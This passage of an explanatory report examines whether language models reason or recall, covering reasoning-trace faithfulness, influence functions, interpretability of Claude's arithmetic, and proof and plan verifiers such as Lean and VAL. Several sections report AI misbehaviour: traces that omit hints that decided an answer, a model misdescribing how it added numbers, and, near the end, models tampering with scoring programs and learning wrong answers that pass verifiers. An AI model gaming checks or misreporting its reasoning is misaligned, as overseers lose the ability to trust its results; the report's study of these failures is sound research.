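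People also give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. A model's written reasoning seems similar when it omits a hint that affected the answer.

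The comparison with the shoppers is limited because they explained their choices after making them. A model writes its trace before the answer and takes the trace as input, so the trace can affect the answer. The psychology also suggests that an unfaithful trace doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to reason, since people who misreport their reasons may still have reasoned.

### The case against reading traces as thoughts

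In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop treating traces as a record of thinking. One of their reasons is that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. Another is that the models learned from human writing, and so produce phrases such as "wait" and "aha". A person who writes "aha" has usually just realised something, but when a model writes it, the only thing that changes for the next prediction is that the text now contains the word.

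Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine he thought the chances that the training encourages faithful traces were "not very high".

Reading traces as thoughts can also mislead users. In one study by Kambhampati's group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, right or wrong, if it came with a trace or a summary of one. Making traces easier to read may also make models less accurate. DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 model without examples of human-readable reasoning, and the model's traces mixed English and Chinese. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the model's accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on tidy English traces. They would let models write whatever best helps them reach correct answers, and would base trust on a check of the answer.

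They accept that traces improve performance. They suggest that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely without describing how the model found it. Kambhampati compared this to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory.

The jogged memory fits his hypothesis of approximate retrieval, but the experiments with dots support it less well. There are 10²⁴ possible lists of twelve two-digit numbers, so a small model that solves 3SUM almost perfectly can't have stored the answers. It has to compare the numbers in the question, and it does this without writing down the comparisons, so a reader can't follow its work from the text. Since a meaningless trace can accompany genuine computation, evidence that a trace is meaningless isn't evidence that the model recalled its answer.

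### The case for grading traces

In "Measuring AI Reasoning", Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces are often unfaithful but draw the opposite conclusion. They want researchers to measure how faithful and valid a model's traces are, and to train models to improve on both. Without traces, an outsider usually has only the final answers, which reveal even less about the process. Training seems to help. Liu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models to produce more faithful traces without making their answers less accurate.

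Kambhampati and colleagues object to users taking a trace at face value. Nwadike and colleagues also say that the presence of a trace proves nothing, and propose to test it by changing steps and checking each one. The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about whether faithful traces are achievable and whether they would be worth a loss of accuracy. Nobody has settled either question. The maze experiments show that rewards for correct answers can make traces less valid, but they didn't include a reward for valid steps.

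*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two. It distinguishes the tokens in a trace from the English text a reader sees in them. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and researchers should ask what that state is before assuming it matches the English meaning. This fits the results well, because it would explain how a trace can be necessary for tracking a long series of swaps and still omit the hint that decided an answer.

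Written reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful to help distinguish reasoning from recall. If a model's steps are valid, change appropriately when the question changes, and lead to a different answer when a tester alters one of them, the model very probably reasoned, even if it also did some work that it didn't write down. A negative result is much less informative. If the answer stays the same when the tester alters a step, the model may have recalled the answer, worked it out internally or corrected the altered step.

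### Summaries instead of traces

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic show users at most a summary of their models' reasoning. The figures for decorative steps therefore come from open-weight models such as Kimi-K2.6, and may not hold for the latest commercial ones.

People can easily confuse a model's reasoning trace with a summary of it. OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought behind its proof on the unit distance problem, which two human experts had produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. But Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought, and that anyone could look at it. Mathematicians can learn from the summary how the proof works, but a tester can't corrupt a step in it to see whether the answer changes, because the model had already finished the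 proof when the experts wrote the summary.

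## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

A tester who sees only a model's text has to infer how the model produced it. Researchers with the training data can look for the documents that taught the model to give an answer, and those with the parameters can change part of the computation while it runs and see what happens to the answer. Some of their results could not be obtained from a transcript, although most concern short questions and fairly old models.

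### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A model that recalls the height of Mount Everest should rely on training documents that state the height, whereas a model that works out (7 − 4) × 7 should have learned from documents that show how to do similar calculations, even if none contains that exact calculation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

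The obvious way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Let L(x, θ) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts document x, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss. Now give document x a little extra weight in that average. The influence of x is the rate at which the log-probability of the model's answer, f, changes as the extra weight grows from zero:

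I(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(x, θ*) describes how the loss on x changes with each parameter. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the parameters that the extra weight would cause. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how steeply the loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by ∇f(θ*) converts the shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

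A toy model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. The data are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the average, 5. H is 1 and the derivative of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so giving the 9 extra weight ε should raise θ by about 4ε. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, so θ should fall to about 3.67. It actually falls to 3, the average of 2 and 4. The estimate is rough because we removed a third of the data, and it would be much closer if we removed one number among thousands.

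For a language model, H is too large to compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller set of fine-tuning data and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

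Even with these approximations, ranking all the pre-training data for one question would take about as much computation as pre-training itself. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million documents and used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving simple equations.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample with answers to individual steps, but these weren't among the most influential.

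The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For every slope question, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included a document that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

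Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. This seems unlikely for sums as simple as 7 − 4, and it wouldn't explain why the documents that did rank highly were so relevant. They had also expected reasoning to draw on a wider spread of documents, but in the larger model the top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. They suggest that this result, which fits their conclusion less well, may be noise.

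*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pre-training models on data generated by explicit algorithms improved particular algorithmic skills. Both studies suggest that models can learn stored procedures. But influence functions show only where an ability came from, and a model trained on many explanations of a method may have learned something other than the method.

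### Models that have seen only letter puzzles

Researchers who generate all the training data themselves know exactly what a model has seen. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025; not the group that measured decorative steps) trained models from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. Rotation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string before the answer.

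The models got everything right when tested on the same combinations of operations they were trained on. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, then tested them on shift–shift. The intermediate string was always correct, but the answer was correct only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models fell back on the most similar combination they had seen. Given APPLE, for example, they would correctly write PPLEA but then rotate it to CCYRN instead of shifting it again to get PLEAP.

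Models trained only on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate instead got all the answers right but all the written steps wrong. Both orders produce the same final string, so the models could use the order they had learned and still get the right answer.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, sometimes adding or dropping letters so that the result had four. The researchers call this kind of reasoning a "brittle mirage" and attribute it to memorised or interpolated patterns.

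The models hadn't learned the intended rule, but little in their training data favoured it. Every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so the rule "after a shift, rotate" fitted the data just as well as the intended rule, "do what the second instruction says". A person would choose the intended rule because they have followed instructions before, but these models had seen only letter puzzles. When the researchers fine-tuned them on data that included the unseen combination, the models started to handle it even when it made up only about 0.015% of the examples.

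The paper also offers a theorem, which limits how badly a model can do on new questions. Leaving out a small term for the size of the training sample, it is

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ

where B is the largest possible loss on a question and Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how different the test questions are from the training questions. If the two sets don't overlap at all, as in the shift–shift experiment, Δ is 1 and the theorem limits the loss to at least 2B. But the loss can never exceed B anyway. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail on unfamiliar questions without giving any reason to expect that it will.

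Such experiments are often criticised because small models may not represent large ones. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this criticism. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion on the same puzzles, and found similar trends throughout. But the variety of the training data and changes that appear only in larger models may matter more than the number of parameters. For example, Anthropic reports that the proportion of internal features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

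In The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the reporter found that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro easily handled a question on which the researchers had seen a Gemini model contradict itself. That model worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. One question can't show much, and the earlier tests with made-up logical operators and renamed planning problems are better evidence that the letter-puzzle results don't carry over to large models.

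### From Dallas to Austin

The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. A model could give this answer by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or by using a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, completes this sentence. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. Because single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, the researchers first trained a more readable replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features. They traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. They then tested the resulting hypothesis about Claude by changing the features' activity in Claude itself.

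The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named the capital of another state. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, because the replacement should not produce California's capital in a model that had only linked Dallas to Austin.

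But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside the two-step route. Claude therefore both combined two stored facts and used a stored association to produce a single word.

### How language models add

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a stored table of single-digit sums to get the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

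When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They found nothing inside the model that matched the carrying. Claude gave this explanation after the answer, just as the shoppers explained their choice of stockings after choosing, so it isn't quite the same as an unfaithful reasoning trace.

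This closely resembles the combination of shortcuts imagined earlier for the Summation Room. Those shortcuts left the middle digits to guesswork, but the estimate and the last digit are enough to add two-digit numbers. They wouldn't be enough for ten-digit numbers unless the model wrote out its working and did one small sum at a time.

Claude uses the same features in other contexts. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when Claude was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that Claude was calculating the year rather than recalling a memorised citation.

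Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. To find which parts of the model were needed for arithmetic, they recorded its internal activity on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and inserted that activity, one part at a time, while the model worked on another, such as 226 − 68. If replacing a part's activity made the right answer much less likely, the model had been relying on that part. Only about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers were necessary.

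The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each makes certain answers slightly more probable. No single neuron determines that 226 − 68 is 158, but together they can make 158 the most probable answer. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

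Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a robust algorithm. These heuristics can answer sums the model has never seen, but they don't always work. When the model made a mistake, it usually had plenty of relevant rules, but they supported the right answer too weakly. The rules built up gradually in Pythia, a model whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. The researchers found no sign that the model had started with another method.

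This complicates the results from influence functions. A model trained on documents full of worked subtractions could learn the procedure they show, but it could equally well learn a few hundred rules of thumb. In both cases the model would learn from documents that show the method, and the same documents would help with many different sums.

There are two reasons not to assume that all models do arithmetic this way. Nikankin and colleagues devised the categories themselves, so they may have missed structure that people wouldn't recognise. The four models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard for them to calculate column by column. The researchers say a model that reads each digit separately might use a different method.

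### Removing the parts that few inputs use

A third group tried to separate memorisation from reasoning throughout a model, without tracing particular answers. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the same matrix H that appears in influence functions. If training has reached a minimum and we move the parameters a small distance ε in a direction v, the loss rises by about

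½ ε² vᵀHv

The quantity vᵀHv is the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is high, even a slight change to the parameters in that direction makes the model's predictions much worse.

The curvature is high for a single memorised passage, because the model can recite the passage only if certain parameters are exactly right. But each passage depends on different parameters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and that each has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The average curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that matters slightly for every passage, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and leave the mechanisms they share.

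The researchers made this change in three layers of OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public. Before the change, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. They then compared its accuracy on various tasks before and after the change.

| Task | Share of the original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
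| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The table can be read as a scale from recall at the top to reasoning at the bottom, in which case arithmetic would depend on memory more than factual questions do. One example supports this reading. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The altered model wrote the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still choose the right operations but had lost some of its ability to carry them out.

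Merullo and colleagues are more cautious, and say they can only speculate about why performance fell more on some tasks. They say the removed directions might contain precise mechanisms for calculation as well as memorised material. Their results on facts suggest that the method detects how many inputs use a part of the model, rather than memorisation. Accuracy hardly fell on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on uncommon ones, such as who runs a company. A model has to store both kinds, so a widely used part can still hold memorised facts.

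The gains in logic also need careful interpretation, because at least one is hard to count as better reasoning. In the researchers' example, the altered model correctly evaluates "False or not True and False" as false, while the original had answered "true". But both versions wrongly evaluate "False or not True" as true along the way. The altered model then happens to get the right result because it joins the parts with "and" instead of "or".

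*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related measure to image generators. It finds that curvature can show when a model as a whole has started memorising its training images, but not how often it has copied a particular one. If the same is true of language models, curvature would be of little use for telling whether a particular answer was recalled.

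### Would a complete account settle the dispute?

Even if researchers traced every step by which Claude adds 36 and 59, and everyone accepted the result, people could still disagree about whether to call the addition reasoning. Kambhampati could point out that the model looks up 6 + 9 in a stored table and estimates the rest from sums it has seen, which sounds like approximate retrieval. Bubeck could point out that it computes two intermediate results from the question and combines them. The definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning* would probably exclude the addition because it involves no search, while the one used in this report would include it.

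The experiments rule out the two simplest explanations of how the models do these small sums, that they look up whole answers or carry digits as schoolchildren do. They also show that asking which of two processes produced an answer can be a mistake, because both produced "Austin".

Researchers are far from a complete account of how models answer harder questions. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to use. Their examples involve a few words of output, whereas the model that produced the proof on the unit distance problem had written a very long text. Each token of such a text could come from stored patterns and rules of thumb even if the argument as a whole was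 new, so tracing single tokens may not explain how the model found the proof.

Few people can gather this kind of evidence. Ruis and colleagues needed Cohere's private training data, and several of them worked there. Anthropic's own researchers traced the computation inside Claude. Outsiders can study open models such as Llama and OLMo, but they have neither the parameters nor the training data of the leading commercial systems, so they depend on what the companies choose to investigate and publish.

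## What soundness means and how outputs are checked

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its training data or parameters, but they can often check its answers. Many would say an answer only has to be sound. Logicians and computer scientists use "sound" in different senses, and in conversation it often means "good".

Pupils sometimes discover that they can simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. This leaves 1/4, which is correct. But the argument is invalid, because crossing out a digit isn't dividing by a number. The same trick turns 13/34 into 1/4, when its real value is about 0.38. The example helps to separate four things:

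- A correct answer is true, or does what the task requires. 1/4 is correct however the pupil arrived at it.
- A sound argument has true premises and valid steps, so its conclusion must be true. Dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 gives a sound argument for 1/4.
- A sound procedure never gives a wrong output. Crossing out shared digits is unsound, because it fails on 13/34.
- A high success rate means that a procedure is usually right on a particular set of questions. On 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, crossing out digits is right every time.

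A table of correct products is a sound procedure, although it contains no arguments. A good mathematician nearly always produces sound arguments but is not a sound procedure, because even good mathematicians make mistakes.

A procedure is complete if it gives every correct output. A verifier is a program or person that accepts or rejects proposed answers. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a correct one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

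### A model that proposes and a verifier that checks

Kambhampati's proposal for using language models relies on this distinction. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a system that works in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The model translates the plan into whatever format each verifier needs.
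3. Several verifiers, called critics, examine the plan. Hard critics check that it is correct, for instance that each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
4. If a critic objects, it sends back anything from "try again" to a full list of errors, and a controller combines the objections into a new prompt.
5. The system returns the plan once every hard critic accepts it, or gives up after a fixed number of rounds.

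If the hard critics are sound, the whole system is sound, even if the model only guesses. Its completeness depends on the model, because the critics can't accept a plan that the model never proposes.

Kambhampati's group tried this with VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the available actions. GPT-4 alone had solved about 35% of 600 Blocks World problems. When VAL sent back errors for up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% in Blocks World and 70% in Logistics, another standard planning domain. In the remaining cases the system returned no plan, which is much better than returning a faulty one. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, the success rate was only about 10%. VAL was just as reliable with the new names, but the model seldom proposed a workable plan.

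Travel planning is harder to formalise, because an itinerary has to fit both a budget and common sense, such as not visiting the same museum every day. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) tested the loop on 180 travel requests. The loop met all the requirements for 15% of them, against 2.2% when the model simply reasoned step by step. The improvement is large, but the loop still produced no itinerary for most requests.

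People take no part in the loop itself. Kambhampati warns in a Communications of the ACM post that someone who knows the answer can unintentionally steer a model towards it, as happened with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' unconscious movements.

The model can't simply check its own work either, according to Kambhampati and colleagues. They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at recognising a correct colouring than at producing one. Letting it criticise its own attempts made the results worse, because it was both an incomplete verifier, rejecting correct colourings, and an unsound one, going on to accept wrong colourings.

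Without help, newer models plan far better than GPT-4. In the renaming experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning tasks. But it failed on the other 115, so someone who wanted to carry out its plans would still need a program like VAL to check which ones would work.

VAL's guarantee also depends on how accurately the problem is described. If the description of a delivery problem leaves out how much a lorry can carry, VAL will accept a plan that overloads the lorry. In Kambhampati's framework, a language model may help to write the description, and in the travel experiments models wrote some of the critics. A person then has to check those critics, because an error in one affects every plan it examines.

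### What Lean checks

Lean checks proofs, as VAL checks plans. A mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean expands the proof into small steps, and a part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Readers can therefore accept a proof that passes without trusting its author or understanding the argument.

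Two loopholes are easy to detect. Lean lets an author write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, or add new axioms, which could include the conclusion. A serious check therefore confirms that the proof contains no "sorry" and adds no axioms.

It is harder to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They might ask Lean to check a proof that beyond every number N there are two different primes p and q with (p − q)² ≤ 4. In ordinary arithmetic, 5 and 11 don't qualify, because (5 − 11)² is 36. But Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 5 − 11 is 0 and (5 − 11)² is also 0. Any two different primes therefore qualify if the smaller comes first, and the statement follows from the theorem that there are infinitely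 many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

Only a person who knows what the statement was supposed to mean can catch this. A text discussed in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026) says that many entries in a database of open problems are easy to misinterpret, and that an expert still has to judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended question. Judging this usually takes much less work than checking the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions from its standard library, while Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines.

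A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but their argument was deliberately wrong. They wrote that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor can be negative. Both steps fail at x = 0, where the expression is 1, the product is −1 and the first factor is negative. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was correct.

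The same paper examines OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and the company released a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and it is also proved differently.

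Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the result is correct and the Lean proof is sound, but the written proof that mathematicians are trying to read still needs to be checked by other means.

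Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether a program will ever stop. A mathematician could still compare one paper with its Lean version line by line, though this could take months for a very long proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

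On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some results came with Lean proofs, but "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to the release notes quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math* (2026).

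A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, fixing some proofs and correcting some claims. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

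Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that isn't the error rate, because it counts only the errors that somebody had found and couldn't repair within a day. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. There seems to be no independent count of how many of the others are correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

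Lean proofs cover some parts of the release much better than others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has done much to promote Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

One of the best-known results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, does have a Lean certificate. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he is "pretty sure" of the proof because of the certificate, although almost nobody understands the proof yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards the conjecture for many years, but she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it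 without an AI system's help.

Without Lean, an unreadable proof is a serious problem, because it can be checked only by people who can't follow it and language models that make mistakes. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and being told it was "a serious hallucination". We can't tell from that answer alone whether the result is wrong or the model made a mistake.

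### How much an imperfect check is worth

Suppose that a fraction r of a model's proposals is correct. A verifier accepts correct proposals with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

A sound verifier has b = 0, so if it accepts any outputs, the share is 1 whatever r and a are, and a poor model wastes time but causes no errors.

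The table shows what a verifier would accept from 100,000 proposals if it accepted every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones.

| Proposals that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but the share of accepted proposals that are correct falls from about 92% when one proposal in ten is correct to about 9% when only one in a thousand is. The same problem occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is good.

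A loop like Kambhampati's makes this easy to miss because the user sees only the proposal that passed. If the attempts are independent and one in a thousand is correct, a sound verifier would take 1,000 attempts on average to accept one, while the verifier in the table would take about 91. The faulty system therefore appears 11 times faster, but about 91% of the answers it returns are wrong.

Hard problems need a very accurate verifier. If only one proposal in a thousand is correct and the user wants 99% of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier can accept only about one wrong proposal in 100,000. If two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, which raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% with one verifier to 91% with two. A second copy of the model that wrote a proof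 may well overlook the same gap, so this gain can't be assumed for the random conjectures, where Jenne and colleagues used a new copy of the model as the check.

This is one way the difference between recall and reasoning can matter even to a user who only looks at outputs. Suppose a model relies mainly on stored patterns and gets 10% of familiar problems right but only 0.1% of unfamiliar ones. A user who found the system reliable on familiar problems would be badly misled about its reliability on unfamiliar ones, even though the verifier hadn't changed.

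The 1% figure also holds only if the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for any answer the verifier accepts, so the model may learn to produce wrong answers that pass. The error rate after such training can be much higher than the rate measured before it.

### Faulty tests of software

Programmers usually check code by running it on test cases. These tests are seldom sound, because they cover only a few inputs, and they can also be incomplete, rejecting correct code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, gives a model the code of a real project and a description of a fault, then runs tests on the model's repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct repairs, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A test might require a function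 name that the task never mentions.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model could repair every fault correctly and still lose a good part of its score. Such tests can also reward recall. A model that has memorised the project's original repair will use the expected name, while one that works out an equally good repair may use a different name and fail. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A pass on a faulty task may therefore be evidence that the model had memorised the repair.

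Tests that accept too much cause the opposite problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The results METR published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider them robust.

An invented example shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It completes nine legitimately, passes four by tampering with the program that scores them, and fails seven. If the four count as successes, the model passes 65% of the time, and its time horizon is longer than eight hours. If they count as failures, it passes 45% of the time, and its horizon is shorter. If they are left out, it passes nine of 16, or 56%. The scoring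 program records 13 passes in every case, so the evaluators can find the four only by looking at how the model obtained them.

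## The argument that only soundness matters, premise by premise

Someone who has a proof that Lean accepts, or a plan that VAL accepts, may reasonably ask why it matters whether a model recalled it or worked it out. The case for dropping the question runs roughly as follows:

1. People who use an answer need it to be correct.
2. If a sound check has accepted an answer, knowing where it came from adds nothing to its warrant, meaning whatever entitles someone to believe it.
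3. Behavioural tests can't settle whether a model reasoned or recalled.
4. Therefore, researchers and users should aim at sound answers and drop the question of process.

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that nothing about a model matters except whether its answers are sound. The weak version is that, in practice, developers should aim for soundness and users should insist on it, though other things about a model may also be worth knowing. The weak version therefore leaves room for studying how models work, which would be pointless if the strong version were true.

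### Turing, Reichenbach and their successors

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of how well a machine could do in his imitation game, because he didn't want an opinion poll to decide what "think" means. He also allowed for machines whose builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked because the builders had used largely experimental methods, which is a fair description of a trained language model.

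Turing's proposal differs from the modern argument because his game rewards humanlike answers rather than sound ones. In one of his sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621, although the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, which may be deliberate, since a person could easily make it.

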